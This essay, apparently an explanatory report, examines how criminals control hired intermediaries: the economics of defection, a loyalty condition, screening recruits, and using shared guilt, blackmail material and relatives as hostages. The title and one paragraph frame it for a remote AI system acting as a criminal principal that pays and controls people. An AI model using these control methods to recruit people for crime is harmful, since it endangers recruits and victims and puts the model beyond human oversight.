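# Defection, theft and informing by hired criminal intermediaries, and what a remote AI principal could do about them

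## Why can't criminals simply trust the people they hire?

Few people who live by crime do all the work themselves. Drug importers hire pilots and couriers, bookmakers take bets through agents on commission, and tax evaders pay front persons to hold shares on paper. Whoever does the hiring is the principal, and the person hired is the intermediary. Defection is any betrayal of the principal by the intermediary, such as stealing, selling secrets or talking to the police.

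Economists study the lawful version of this relationship as the principal-agent problem. *Harmony and Disharmony* (2006), a study of captured al-Qaeda documents by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, says the problem arises when a principal delegates something to an agent who wants different things, and can neither watch the agent perfectly nor be sure of punishing a lapse. A restaurant owner who employs a cashier has this problem too, but can usually manage it with an employment contract, till records, an accountant who checks them, and the option of calling the police. A criminal principal has almost none of these safeguards.

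### What illegality takes away

The standard account comes from the economist Peter Reuter, who had studied bookmaking, loansharking and the illegal lottery called "numbers" in 1970s New York. In the National Institute of Justice's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985), Reuter started from three facts about an illegal trade: courts will not enforce its contracts, the police may seize its assets, and everyone in it risks arrest. So a principal cannot sue a courier who keeps the money. Garoupa (1999), in *Optimal Law Enforcement and Criminal Organization*, notes that criminals who make a useful complaint to the police about violence also expose their own business. The same is true of a complaint about theft.

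(The loss of contracts is not quite total. Henrik Sigstad (2025), in *How Is Illegal Activity Organized?*, used a language model to code how the parties came to trust each other in 6,486 cases of illegal dealing. In 19% of the corruption cases they leaned on a formally legal contract, such as a consultancy agreement. In drug trafficking, what a cheat stood to lose was usually the relationship itself. Sigstad had still to check the coding against a human-coded sample, so the percentages are provisional.)

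Written records are also a problem, because they are evidence. Reuter adds that no reputable auditor would check an illegal firm's books, and that an underworld specialist would be a bad substitute, because someone who knew the finances of many enterprises would make the ideal informant. Yet covert groups often keep records. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) reviews 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups. Fifty-seven reported serious agency problems, and 25 described monitoring that put the group's own security at risk. In 1986, French police captured a large cache of papers from the Basque group ETA, which led to a series of damaging raids. A year later they caught an ETA leader carrying a chart of the organization. Presumably the leaders thought it was worse not to know what their own people were doing.

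Secret work is hard to watch directly. Angelo De Carlo, a New Jersey mafioso whose office was bugged by investigators in the 1960s, strongly suspected that the manager of one of his numbers banks was cheating him. He repeatedly tried to confirm it but, by Reuter's account, never disciplined the man.

A new recruit may also be a police officer. One undercover policeman rose quickly through a numbers bank and said this was because turning up on time at the right place made him an outstanding performer among criminals. The FBI agent Joseph Pistone spent six years inside New York's Bonanno family as "Donnie Brasco", a case that the sociologist Paolo Campana recalls in the Royal Canadian Mounted Police article *A matter of mistrust*. More recently, the FBI also secretly operated ANOM, an encrypted messaging network whose distributors supplied more than 12,000 devices to criminals in 100 countries,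 according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Tom Allard reported that the operation tracked over 300 crime groups and led to more than 800 arrests.

ANOM is also an example of the state rewarding betrayal. Its developer, a former drug trafficker, agreed to work with the FBI in 2018 for $100,000 plus expenses and the chance of a shorter sentence, according to a court document reported by the Kyiv Post. Such deals are common. Reuter assumes that police rank the people in a market by importance, that a minor figure can generally stay free by informing on a bigger one, and that everyone involved knows this. Informing is therefore mostly a threat to employers, who gain little by informing on their employees.

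Intermediaries also have reason to distrust the people who hire them. The law limits how far the head of a lawful firm can cheat the staff, but Leeson and Rogers point out in *Organizing Crime* that it is useless against a criminal boss who can use violence. A wage promised by such a boss is worth less than its face value because the boss may not pay it.

Reuter concluded that these pressures keep illegal enterprises small and short-lived. Only a few criminal organizations have sworn members bound for life. *How Similar Are Modern Criminal Syndicates to Traditional Mafias?* (Reuter and Paoli, 2020) contrasts the rituals, invented kinship and lifelong commitments of mafias with the narrow employment terms common in other illegal enterprises. A hired courier works under such narrow terms. Online trade may be less fragmented than the trade Reuter studied in New York. *Disorganized crime?* applied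 his theory to 80 arrest cases and 10 interviews with drug vendors on hidden websites, and found structured trust and a high degree of organization.

### The wrong person, or the right one tempted

A principal who hires someone faces two risks. The first, which economists call adverse selection, is hiring someone who was always going to steal. People differ in ways the employer cannot see, and the less reliable ones are more likely to take the job. The second, moral hazard, is that even a fairly decent person may steal when left alone with a suitcase of cash, because the employer cannot see what the agent does after being hired.

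Reuter describes adverse selection in underworld lending, though he calls it "moral hazard". Lenders cannot tell a careful bookmaker from a reckless one, so they charge both a high rate. The careful one declines to borrow, which leaves the lender with the riskiest borrowers. Hiring can have the same problem if the people most willing to accept a dangerous job are those with the fewest scruples about robbing their employer.

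In practice the two problems make each other worse. Jacob Shapiro, writing on terrorist finance, argues that the most committed members volunteer for the most dangerous missions, so those who last for years tend to be less committed. Handling money is also safer than carrying out attacks, so it attracts people who would balk at greater risk. Leaders then have to entrust funds to these people. Financial and logistical work was in fact safer, and the Combating Terrorism Center counted only one death among 32 financiers and logisticians removed from the global jihadist movement between January 2001 and December 2003. But the survivors' weaker commitment is inferred from the difference in danger, and nobody measured it directly.

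Screening, if it works, helps with adverse selection, but it does little about a courier who was honest when hired and later carries ten times as much money.

### Four ways to defect

The most obvious risk is theft. The Norwegian shipping magnate Anders Jahre hid companies behind a nominee, Thorleif Monsen, who owned the shares only on paper. Sigstad recounts that after Jahre died, Monsen moved the assets to his own bank in the Cayman Islands and created foundations for himself and his family. Jahre's heirs were shut out by the same secrecy that had kept the tax authorities away.

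Skimming means repeatedly taking small amounts in the hope that nobody notices. According to a note from al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, the group's explosives expert drew 75,000 rupees for family tickets to Egypt, made reservations for 40,000 and kept the remaining 35,000. People who skim do not always think of themselves as disloyal, and the expert maintained that he was entitled to the money.

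A hired criminal can sell information to a rival, a robber or the state. ANOM's developer sold the FBI a way to read other criminals' messages. Informing is the broader act of giving the authorities information about one's principal or accomplices, whether for money, for leniency or out of anger. At Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction firm that paid $788 million in bribes, 77 executives signed plea bargains, and the records the firm had used to organize the scheme became evidence.

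Theft can lead to informing, because an intermediary who is caught stealing may become a witness against the principal to protect himself. Jamal al-Fadl stole from al-Qaeda, got caught, went on the run and approached the US government to save himself and his family.

### The loyalty condition

When no court can enforce an agreement, each side has to want to keep it. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, describes how a party weighs the gain from cheating against the future benefits it will lose once the other side finds out and ends the deal. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, likewise assume that traders can enforce a deal only by threatening to end the relationship. Criminal principals can also punish defectors, and they can hold something that a defector would lose.

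This gives a condition for loyalty, which takes a few steps to derive. Suppose an intermediary earns w a month and could earn u in the best alternative. Keeping the job is then worth w − u a month more than losing it. This month's pay arrives either way, so only later months matter. A dollar next month counts for less than a dollar today, partly because people are impatient and partly because the job may have ended by then. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on next month, δ² the weight on the month after, and so on. (If impatience alone gives a weight of 0.99 and the job has a 91% chance of surviving each month, δ is about 0.9.) The future value of the job is

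(w − u)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = δ(w − u)/(1 − δ)

A defector gives that up. The defector also runs a chance p of a punishment that costs S, which is an expected loss of pS, and forfeits a hostage worth H. A hostage here is anything of value that a person loses by breaking a promise; it need not be a human being. Against these losses stands G, the one-time gain from defecting. The intermediary does at least as well by staying loyal when

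δ(w − u)/(1 − δ) + pS + H ≥ G

Suppose, as a made-up base case, that δ = 0.9, w − u = $1,000 a month, p = 0.5, S = $100,000, H = $45,000 and G = $100,000. The job's future value is 0.9 × $1,000 / 0.1 = $9,000. The left side is $9,000 + $50,000 + $45,000 = $104,000, which is slightly more than G, so the intermediary stays loyal.

A small change is enough to make defection pay. If the job is a one-off, the future term disappears and the left side falls to $95,000. Defection also pays if the chance of punishment drops from 50% to 45%, which leaves $99,000. A principal with no punishment and no hostage would need a monthly premium of about $11,100, instead of $1,000, to keep the same person from defecting.

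The methods of control change different terms. Higher pay increases w. Principals can also select people who are patient (high δ) or have poor alternatives (low u). Shared guilt and compromising information raise H. Violence raises S, while surveillance raises p by making betrayal easier to trace. A reputation system, in which others hear about the betrayal and refuse to deal with the defector, lowers u. Smaller consignments and fewer shared secrets lower G. Hiring relatives changes several terms. Reuter notes that relatives expect to keep their jobs for longer, and Campana notes that the principal can more easily find and punish their kin. The state makes control harder. Arrests shorten jobs and so lower δ, leniency and rewards raise G, and witness protection lowers p.

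The term p is the *extra* chance of punishment that defection brings. Reuter observes that criminal employers punish on weak proof, so loyal employees are sometimes punished too. If a loyal intermediary in the base case already faces a 10% chance of the same punishment, the threat contributes only $40,000 to the left side, which falls to $94,000, and the condition for loyalty no longer holds. The formula also assumes that the principal always notices the betrayal, which is often false for skimming. If the principal has only an even chance of noticing (and p already allows for this), the expected loss of job and hostage halves to $27,000, and the left side is $77,000. A skimmer gains less than an outright thief but is also less likely to be noticed, so skimming can be profitable where outright theft would not be.

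The formula's bigger weakness is psychological. Some offenders grab the money on impulse, without any such calculation. Others stay loyal out of affection even when the calculation favors leaving. The formula also represents fear poorly. It gives a 1% chance of losing $5 million the same weight as a 50% chance of losing $100,000, but I doubt many people would experience a small chance of being murdered as equivalent to a likelier, smaller loss.

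Every term depends on what the intermediary believes, which can be far from the facts. A principal can raise p just by bluffing well, and being dangerous doesn't help if the intermediary doesn't know about it. The underworld's reputation for violence may also be misleading. In *Organized Crime and Trust*, Von Lampe and Johansen (2004) drew on their research into black markets for alcohol in Norway and cigarettes in Germany, and found that breaches of trust were fairly common and did not necessarily bring a violent response. Their evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that p is often lower than outsiders suppose, and that criminals can keep working together despite considerable mistrust.

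The derivation doesn't require the principal to be human. An AI system that can message and pay strangers can already offer someone w, so it can act as the principal. It is much less clear what such a system could use to support p, S and H, since it has no body and no loyal local staff.

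## How do criminals pick recruits who will not betray them?

A principal can satisfy the loyalty condition with modest pay and little fear by hiring people who are patient or who could not earn much elsewhere. But every applicant, including the thief and the undercover police officer, has a reason to look like that kind of person.

### Signals that are expensive to fake

The best-known account of this problem is the sociologist Diego Gambetta's *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), which borrows from economics the idea of a costly signal, meaning an act or mark that only the right sort of person can manage. Claiming to be a criminal doesn't qualify, because anyone can do it. *Criminal ISO other criminals*, a blog post about the book, quotes a passage in which a professional thief warns that even underworld slang proves little, since some people in the underworld are informers and some outsiders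 learn the language.

Suppose a job is worth $50,000 to whoever gets it, and passing the hiring test costs a real smuggler $10,000 and an impostor $80,000. The test keeps the impostor out, because passing it would mean a loss of $30,000. If faking cost only $30,000, the impostor would come out $20,000 ahead and take the test too. The test works when the job is worth at least what passing costs a genuine recruit but less than what it costs an impostor. It may not keep out an undercover officer, because a police force may value a place inside a gang at far more than any wage the gang pays.

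*Reading People's Faces*, Reason's review of Gambetta's book, gives the example of a facial tattoo, which signals that its wearer expects to spend life in prison or among people who respect prison experience. The tattoo also rules out many lawful jobs, which lowers u, the alternative income in the loyalty condition. Duck of Minerva's *Book Review* recounts Gambetta's view that incompetence can also signal a criminal's loyalty to a boss who provides their only real income, although the boss then has a less capable recruit. Spending time in places that only criminals care to visit is a milder signal.

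A lawful employer can phone an applicant's last boss, but criminals can't easily do this, since anyone who talks freely about past jobs and associates is giving away evidence. Campana, in the RCMP article, adds that information about reputation spreads with difficulty in the underworld and is often unreliable. (Online forums keep some record of past dealings, though under pseudonyms.) So many principals rely instead on things they can check themselves.

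### Relatives

Criminals can judge relatives from long experience. An uncle may have watched a nephew handle money, drink and quarrels for twenty years, which reveals more than any interview could. Police cannot pass off an undercover officer as a relative the recruiter has known for years. Relatives are also easier to find and punish if they betray him. Washington Monthly's *How violence is a source of trust* (2013) describes a study by Campana and Federico Varese that tested family ties, alongside shared knowledge of violence, as a basis for trust in two mafia-like groups.

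Recruiting only relatives leaves a small pool of candidates. A smuggler who needs a pilot may not have a cousin who can fly. Mafias widen the pool by swearing in strangers as brothers, but Reuter and Paoli point out that such lifelong bonds work only on candidates who already hold certain values. Investigators can also map kinship easily, because the state registers births and marriages. And a relative who turns informant may know far more than a hired stranger would.

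Italy offers a rough test because its mafias rely on kinship to different degrees. The basic unit of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, is usually a blood family. Sicily's Cosa Nostra also calls its units families, but these are local groups of sworn members who need not be related. If kinship prevents betrayal, the 'Ndrangheta should produce fewer "collaborators of justice", the Italian term for offenders who testify for the state. The conventional view is that it does. LaC News24's *I 21 pentiti più importanti della 'ndrangheta* calls them a rare commodity in an organization rooted in the family, and a document from the Camera dei deputati, Italy's lower house, also attributes the shortage to family ties.

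The figures give this view only moderate support. According to the Ministero dell'Interno's *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2025), Italy had 753 collaborators under protection on 30 June 2024. Of these, 237 were linked to the Camorra of Naples, 167 to groups in Apulia, 159 to Cosa Nostra and 128 to the 'Ndrangheta. The 'Ndrangheta's number is the lowest of the four, but it is still 80% of Cosa Nostra's. These are counts, not rates, so the comparison also depends on how many members each organization has. A member of the 'Ndrangheta would be about 80% as likely as a member of Cosa Nostra to be a protected collaborator if the two organizations were the same size, but about 40% as likely if the 'Ndrangheta were twice as large. The ministry also files people under the organization they testified about, so some of the 128 may never have belonged to the 'Ndrangheta.

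Any advantage the 'Ndrangheta had seems to have shrunk. The parliamentary document gives 116 collaborators in October 2005, evidently for the 'Ndrangheta alone, so the number has risen slightly since then. The national total fell over roughly the same period. Blitz Quotidiano's *Giustizia mancano i fondi a rischio la protezione dei pentiti* puts it at 1,110 in 2000 and 957 in June 2010. If the 2005 total lay between those two figures, the 'Ndrangheta accounted for 10% to 12% of Italy's collaborators that year, compared with 17% in June 2024.

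This comparison is limited because the figures count everyone under protection, not how many people defect each year. In 2024 the authorities provisionally admitted 71 new collaborators and ended protection for 207. The 'Ndrangheta's share could therefore have grown partly because its collaborators stay in the program longer.

Local reports also suggest that collaborators are less rare than their reputation implies. CalabriaNews24's *Cosenza, la capitale dei pentiti* counts more than 150 who have described the underworld of one Calabrian city, Cosenza, since the 1980s. CalabriaNews24's *Giovani eredi della 'ndrangheta scelgono di rompere col passato* reports that a growing number of bosses' children are looking for a life outside the clan, some by collaborating. Ritual kinship can also fail to prevent informing. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Blitz nel reggino, il pentito «Con Cordì compari di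 vangelo»* (2026) reports that a collaborator described to prosecutors the network of a man he called his *compare di vangelo* (roughly "gospel companion"), a term for a sworn bond within the 'Ndrangheta.

A family business also risks betrayal by relatives who learn its secrets without being recruited. Women made up 7 of the 128 collaborators linked to the 'Ndrangheta and 3 of the 159 linked to Cosa Nostra. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that wives and daughters in Calabria see more of the business than those in Cosa Nostra families.

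Defections can also come in clusters, however recruits are screened. *Nel caso Hydra i pentiti salgono a 8* (Consuelo, 2026) reported that the number of people collaborating with the authorities in the Hydra case, a Milan prosecution of an alleged alliance between several mafias, had reached eight by December 2026. The newest was a man whom investigators link to Gela, in Sicily.

### People from the same place

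A principal who has no more relatives to recruit can turn to people of the same ethnicity or from the same town. This pool is larger, and the principal can still do some checking. Someone who claims to come from a particular village should speak its dialect and know its families, and the principal can ask people there about the applicant's past. An undercover officer from elsewhere would struggle to pass all these checks.

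But the marker is a poor signal of character, because the dishonest members of a community have it too. Immigrants are sometimes exploited by people from their own country. A principal who hires only compatriots also gives up the skills and contacts of everyone else, and police who identify one member of a small community know where to look for the others.

The prominence of some migrant minorities in drug trafficking is weak evidence that their members are especially loyal to each other, although trust is a popular explanation for it. A migrant may have acquaintances at both ends of a smuggling route, speak both languages, and use a dialect on the telephone that local police cannot follow. These advantages would make migrants useful to a trafficker even if they stole as often as anyone else.

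Large drug trafficking groups can also operate without the bonds that mafias cultivate. Reuter and Paoli found that the prominent drug syndicates in Colombia, and almost all of those in Mexico, had neither strict criteria for who counted as a member nor an elaborate culture to secure allegiance. They still became large and rich, though they proved fragile when the state pursued them aggressively. The members of a Colombian syndicate may nearly all be Colombian, so this finding is stronger evidence against the need for sworn brotherhood than against the value of a common background.

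Von Lampe and Johansen raise a more basic objection. If criminals can work together despite mistrust, the fact that two compatriots do business does not show that they trust each other. They may have no better partner, or the sums may be small enough to risk. Where a shared home town does help, it may be because gossip reaches the cheat's neighbors and the principal knows where the cheat's parents live. In terms of the loyalty condition, that would increase the likelihood and severity of punishment, but it would tell the principal little about the recruit's character.

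### Time in prison

A prison term comes closest to Gambetta's ideal. Duck of Minerva notes that third parties can verify it, and that many criminal organizations require new members to have served time. A genuine offender has already served the sentence, so showing the record takes almost no effort. A police officer would have to spend years in prison to get the same record without faking it.

A recruit's time in prison can also reveal something about loyalty, which dialect and kinship do not. Former cellmates can say how the recruit behaved under pressure, and a person who served a long sentence after refusing a deal has turned down at least one chance to inform. The principal must know the case well to rely on that refusal, because a secret informant and the police both have strong reasons to hide a deal.

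Recruiting former prisoners has drawbacks. The police already have their names and fingerprints, and may still be supervising them. All of them have been caught at least once, which counts against them. They are also unsuitable for some work, such as holding shares or opening bank accounts as a front person, for which a clean record is most useful. Some prison gangs keep some control over members after release, but a principal with no connection to such a gang has only the recruit's prison record to rely on.

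The filter has two other weak points. The state runs the prisons and writes the records, so it can in principle fake a criminal past. And some people who have served one long sentence will do almost anything to avoid another, which would make an offer of leniency more attractive to them than to a first offender.

### The officers who got through

Joseph Pistone's six years undercover for the FBI show how long a determined state will work to defeat these tests. According to the publisher's description of his book *Donnie Brasco*, Pistone posed as a jewel thief, infiltrated the Colombo family before the Bonannos, and wrote that on the street "everybody is suspicious of everybody else until you prove yourself". He got past this suspicion. He was Italian American, so the ethnic filter did not exclude him, and he could spend months loitering until he became familiar. Few thieves would spend six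 years gaining a gang's confidence in order to rob it, but the FBI could do so because it was paying Pistone a salary and wanted convictions.

Cases like this show that screening can fail, but not how often it does, because successful infiltrations become public through trials and memoirs, while hardly anyone hears about the officers whom criminals turned away.

Even a test that detected every undercover police officer would not protect a principal from criminals who inform. ANOM's developer, a former trafficker, could have passed any check of his criminal background.

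### The villain's dilemma

Gambetta saw that a criminal needs partners who are willing to cheat other people, but those partners may also be the most likely to cheat the criminal. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma*, Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2024) studied this problem using a laboratory game with 378 students in Rome.

In each of 30 rounds, a student could stay out and collect 2 points, or enter and be paired with someone from a fixed group of six. Students ranked the others as possible partners. Within each pair, the computer made one student the first mover. That student rolled a die in private and reported a number, which could be a lie. The second mover saw the report, then rolled a die and reported a number. If the two numbers matched, each student earned that number of points. If the second mover's number was exactly one lower, the second mover got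 the sum of both and the first mover got nothing. Otherwise, neither earned any points.

Two liars who both report a six earn 6 points each at the experimenters' expense. But if the second mover reports a five after the first reports a six, the second earns 11 points and the first earns none. A first mover who expects this will report a one, the only number that can't be undercut, and both players then earn 1 point. Honest play earns an average of 1.07 points, while staying out earns 2. So it makes sense to enter only with a partner who will lie to the experimenters but won't undercut you.

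The experimenters varied how much the students knew. Some saw only what their current partner had reported in the previous round. Others also saw a symbol identifying that partner, so they could track each person's behavior across rounds. In the public version, students saw the latest reports and symbols of everyone in the group who had played.

| Result | Public reports | Partner's report and symbol | Partner's report only |
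|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions to enter | 93.7% | 81.9% | 84.0% |
| First movers reporting a six | 52.5% | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Second movers answering a six with a six | 73.9% | 44.7% | 41.7% |
| Pairs in which both reported a six | 38.8% | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| Pairs ending in betrayal | 31.2% | 38.8% | 37.4% |

Public information more than tripled the share of pairs that got the best joint result, but nearly a third of pairs still ended in betrayal. Knowing a partner's identity made little difference when nobody else's record was visible. The public display did not show who had been paired with whom, so students could not be sure who had betrayed a partner. But they could see who was reporting sixes, and a reported six is never a betrayal, because a student who undercuts a partner can report a five at most.

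The table also bears on von Lampe and Johansen's point, because on these numbers it paid to work with a partner who was more likely than not to let you down. A first mover gets 2 points by staying out, or 6 points by reporting a six that the partner matches, so reporting a six is better on average if the partner matches it more than one time in three. Even with the least information, second movers matched 41.7% of sixes, which made reporting a six worth about 2.5 points on average.

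Andrighetto and colleagues also had each student report ten die rolls alone before the game, with higher reports earning more money. Cheating on these rolls did not predict who would enter the game, but it did predict who would betray a partner. Each extra point in a student's average report was associated with a 5.6 percentage point rise in the probability of undercutting. An honest student would average about 3.5 and one who always claimed a six would average 6, so the second student would be roughly 14 percentage points more likely to undercut a partner. This supports Gambetta's suspicion, though many dishonest students did not betray their partners.

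By chance, the students in the public version had more experience of laboratory experiments, and they cheated more when alone. The differences between the versions remained when the researchers controlled for this, and also when they dropped the eight most dishonest public groups. A bigger limitation is that nobody in Rome risked prison or a beating, and participants earned only €16.70 on average, including a €5 fee for turning up. A criminal employer would also find the public version hard to copy, because a record of who has cheated whom, and with which partners, would be useful to a prosecutor.

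## How do shared guilt and secrets keep accomplices loyal?

A principal who can't tell which recruits are honest can still try to deter all of them from betrayal. One way is to hold something that a recruit would lose by defecting. This is the hostage, H, in the loyalty condition.

The classic example comes from *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, in which the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagined a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will then talk to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but nothing would enforce the promise after the release. Schelling's solution was for the prisoner to confess to something that the kidnapper could use for blackmail. A prisoner with nothing to confess could commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. Schelling compared the problem to a company's "right" to be sued. Companies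 don't want to be sued, but few people would lend to a company they could not take to court.

Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) applied the idea of hostages to ordinary business. It distinguished commitments, which people make to support an exchange, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage. Sharing a secret to win a partner's trust is a commitment, while digging up a stranger's secret to blackmail them is a threat. Gambetta's *Codes of the Underworld* applied the idea to criminals, among whom information about a person's misdeeds serves as the hostage, and gave examples from corrupt networks and online pedophile rings.

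### How the exchange works

Suppose a smuggler hires a pilot, and they first exchange evidence of past crimes. The pilot gives the smuggler proof of an old insurance fraud, and the smuggler gives the pilot proof of tax evasion. If the pilot then steals the cargo, the smuggler can send the proof of fraud to the police. Prosecuting the pilot for fraud also punishes the theft, even though the police don't know about it.

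Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, point out that this arrangement doesn't require violence, future dealings or reputation. The state carries out the punishment at its own expense. The arrangement can therefore work between people who will do only one job together.

The hostage is usually worth less than the sentence attached to it. Let C be the cost to the pilot of a conviction for fraud, r the chance that the smuggler would report the fraud after a betrayal, and d the chance that the police would uncover it anyway. A loyal pilot already faces the risk d, so if every report leads to a conviction, betrayal adds only

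H = (1 − d) × r × C

With C = $100,000, r = 0.5 and d = 0.1, H is $45,000, the base-case value in the loyalty condition. If the police got better at finding old frauds and d rose to 0.4, H would fall to $30,000. The left side of the condition would drop from $104,000 to $89,000, and the pilot would gain by stealing a cargo worth $100,000. Shared secrets therefore keep accomplices most loyal where the police punish reliably when somebody complains but seldom look for offenders themselves. Gambetta and Przepiorka add that a state with far more rules than it can enforce will generate plenty of usable secrets.

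A secret works as a hostage only if exposing it would harm the person who shared it. Proof of fraud is a weak threat against someone who already faces a life sentence, or who lives where the police would ignore it. The recipient must also be able to verify the secret, because an undercover officer could confess to an invented robbery. A crime committed in front of the recipient solves this problem, but it also makes the recipient a witness the police could use.

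The hardest requirement to meet is that the secret be safe to hand over. A kidnapper can return a hostage, but someone holding a compromising photograph cannot prove that they have destroyed every copy, and may demand money long after the job is done. Outsiders can also obtain the secret. Noel Biderman, then chief executive of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, advised customers to find "someone who's taking the same level of risk as you". Hackers later published the customers' details, exposing them however discreet their partners had been.

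Whoever confesses first also takes a risk, because the other partner has not yet confessed to anything. Schelling advised people who distrust each other to break a bargain into small steps, so that neither side risks more than one step at a time. Criminals could presumably trade minor secrets before major ones.

### One-sided and mutual exposure

Some groups collect secrets only from newcomers. Gambetta and Przepiorka give the example of Skull and Bones, a student society at Yale that has new members disclose a highly embarrassing secret. Criminal and political groups sometimes ask recruits to confess to a crime or commit one. An initiation crime shows the recruits' nerve and skill and also gives the group evidence against them.

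If only the recruit reveals a secret, the group is not bound in return. Its leader can still refuse to pay the recruit or use the secret to demand more work, so a sensible recruit will accept only if the job pays very well. Anyone hired by a distant principal who held their secrets and revealed none would have the same reason to demand high pay.

The ability to incriminate each other binds accomplices together, and some criminals create it deliberately. According to a passage quoted by Washington Monthly, the boss of a Camorra clan near Naples told his men to shoot together when they committed a murder, and each had to fire at least once. Every member of the squad could then incriminate the others.

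Shared guilt is poorly suited to deterring skimming, though. A smuggler who sends the pilot to prison over a missing $500 loses the pilot's services and may prompt the pilot to send the tax records to the police in return. A pilot who understands this may feel safe taking small amounts.

### Relatives as hostages

Some criminals still use human hostages. Giacomo Lauro, who became a state witness, told Italian investigators in 1992 that Colombian cocaine suppliers used to send members of their "family" to Europe to guarantee the family's promises with their lives. Their Calabrian partners sent people to Colombia for the same purpose.

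Campana explains in the RCMP article that where policing is effective, mafias hold information about where a member's relatives live. They do not normally need to lock anyone up. Gambetta and Przepiorka describe mafias publicizing where to find the family of an imprisoned boss they suspect of informing.

A secret has several advantages over a relative as security for a promise. It is easier to hide and store, and people have more misdeeds than close relatives. Exposure harms the person who made the promise, whereas a threat to his brother works only if he cares about his brother. The threat of exposure also depends only on a working police force, not on finding someone willing to hurt a relative.

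Killing a member's relatives also means they can no longer be used as hostages to keep him loyal. During the Sicilian mafia war of the early 1980s, killers murdered eight relatives of the mafioso Tommaso Buscetta, including two sons and a brother, although none of them had a role in the mafia. Buscetta then became a state witness, and the mafia killed more of his family. The first murders may have made it easier for him to defect, since he had fewer relatives left to protect and a strong reason for revenge, but one case can't establish this.

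### A test with hawks and doves

Gambetta and Przepiorka tested the exchange of secrets in a laboratory with 186 students at the University of Bologna. Two players each decided whether to enter a joint venture. If either stayed out, both received €4.50. If both entered, a coin toss put one of them in charge of the proceeds. That player could share, which gave each €6.50, or run off with €8.50 and leave the partner €1 down. Two players who both planned to run off would average €3.75 each, less than the €4.50 they would get by staying out.

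After eight rounds with changing partners, the experimenters gave the label "hawk" to the 94 students who had chosen to run off at least three times and "dove" to the other 92, some of whom had mostly stayed out. The label served as the compromising information. For the next nine rounds, partners saw each other's labels automatically. In the last nine, each student chose whether to reveal their label.

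Some students played these later rounds with a penalty and others without. With the penalty, a player could respond to a venture by paying €0.50 to take €4 from a partner who was visibly a hawk. Nobody could penalize a dove. Two hawks who knew each other's labels could therefore punish each other, and each could choose to do so only if the other did.

The percentages below are calculated from the regression coefficients in Gambetta and Przepiorka's supplement. They cover pairs in which both labels were visible. The remaining decisions were to stay out.

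| Condition | Hawks sharing with hawks | Hawks running off on hawks | Doves sharing with doves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels automatic, no penalty | 23% | 59% | 63% |
| Labels automatic, penalty | 39% | 34% | 79% |
| Labels by choice, no penalty | 10% | 77% | 63% |
| Labels by choice, penalty | 67% | 17% | 75% |

The automatic labels give the cleanest comparison, because every hawk was exposed. With automatic labels, the possibility of a penalty raised sharing between hawks from 23% to 39%. The 67% in the last row is harder to interpret, because it comes from a handful of hawks who had chosen to expose themselves and may already have been more willing to cooperate.

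Most hawks hid their labels when exposure could have helped them. They revealed the label 44% of the time when there was no penalty and only 22% when there was one. Gambetta and Przepiorka had predicted the opposite. Hiding the label did not fool anyone, because partners assumed that a student who hid it was a hawk. So people who need to trust each other may not think of trading secrets, or may be too afraid to.

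Fellow feeling among hawks probably doesn't explain the results, since they mostly ran off on one another when there was no penalty. It is harder to explain why anyone would use the penalty. Imposing it cost €0.50 and recovered none of the money, so a purely selfish player would never do it, and a selfish partner would know this. Running off gained a player €2 and risked a €4 penalty, so the threat deters a selfish hawk only if more than half of the other hawks are vengeful enough to carry it out. The same question arises for real criminals with the term r in the formula for H.

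The experiment also left out much of what makes secrets dangerous. The labels could not leak or be copied, and nobody was arrested and offered a deal. No student misbehaved in order to have something to share, so the results do not directly test initiation crimes.

### What the wiretaps showed

*Cooperation in criminal organizations* (Campana and Varese, 2013) examines two real criminal groups whose telephones the Italian police had tapped for several months. One was a Camorra clan based near Naples, with branches in Scotland and the Netherlands. The other was a Russian mafia group that had moved from Moscow to Rome in the 1990s. The data covered 1,370 contacts among 51 members of the clan and 295 contacts among 22 members of the Russian group.

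Campana and Varese recorded who was in touch with whom, how often, and about which tasks, as well as who was related and which pairs had shared information about violent acts. They then tested whether kinship and shared knowledge of violence predicted contact, using a statistical test designed for networks, where one person's contacts are not independent of another's.

Both predicted cooperation, but violence was the stronger predictor in both groups, even in the Camorra clan, which was built around a family. Pairs who had shared information about violence also cooperated more on tasks for which violence was unnecessary or even harmful, such as obtaining clean bank accounts and laundering money. Killers who telephone each other about killings might just be organizing the next one, but it is harder to explain their work together on bank accounts that way.

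Contact is a poor measure of loyalty. A member who is stealing from the boss may phone him every day, and an informant has good reason to stay in touch. Campana and Varese did not compare how often people with and without shared secrets later betrayed each other.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Two men may work together because each knows about the other's crimes, or they may learn about those crimes because they already work together and trust each other. Both measures also came from the transcripts, so a pair who spoke more often had more chances to mention a murder while the police were listening.

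More recent work deals with some of these problems, but not with shared guilt itself. Calderoni, Lerner and Bright (2025), in *The dynamics of criminal collaboration*, used records from three investigations of the 'Ndrangheta, each covering 592 to 1,056 people. They arranged meetings and phone calls chronologically and found that earlier contact predicted later contact, as did kinship and membership of the same clan.

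Kinship had a stronger effect on meetings than on calls. This is a reason for caution about the earlier ranking of violence above kinship, which was based on telephone contacts. If relatives in Naples and Rome also preferred to talk in person, the wiretaps would have understated how much they worked together.

### How many people should know?

A secret that secures loyalty can also help the police. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) models a criminal group whose members decide whether to give each other damaging information about themselves. A member who has done so is easier to punish and therefore more likely to cooperate. But in the model, when the police catch someone, they also catch everyone whose information that person holds.

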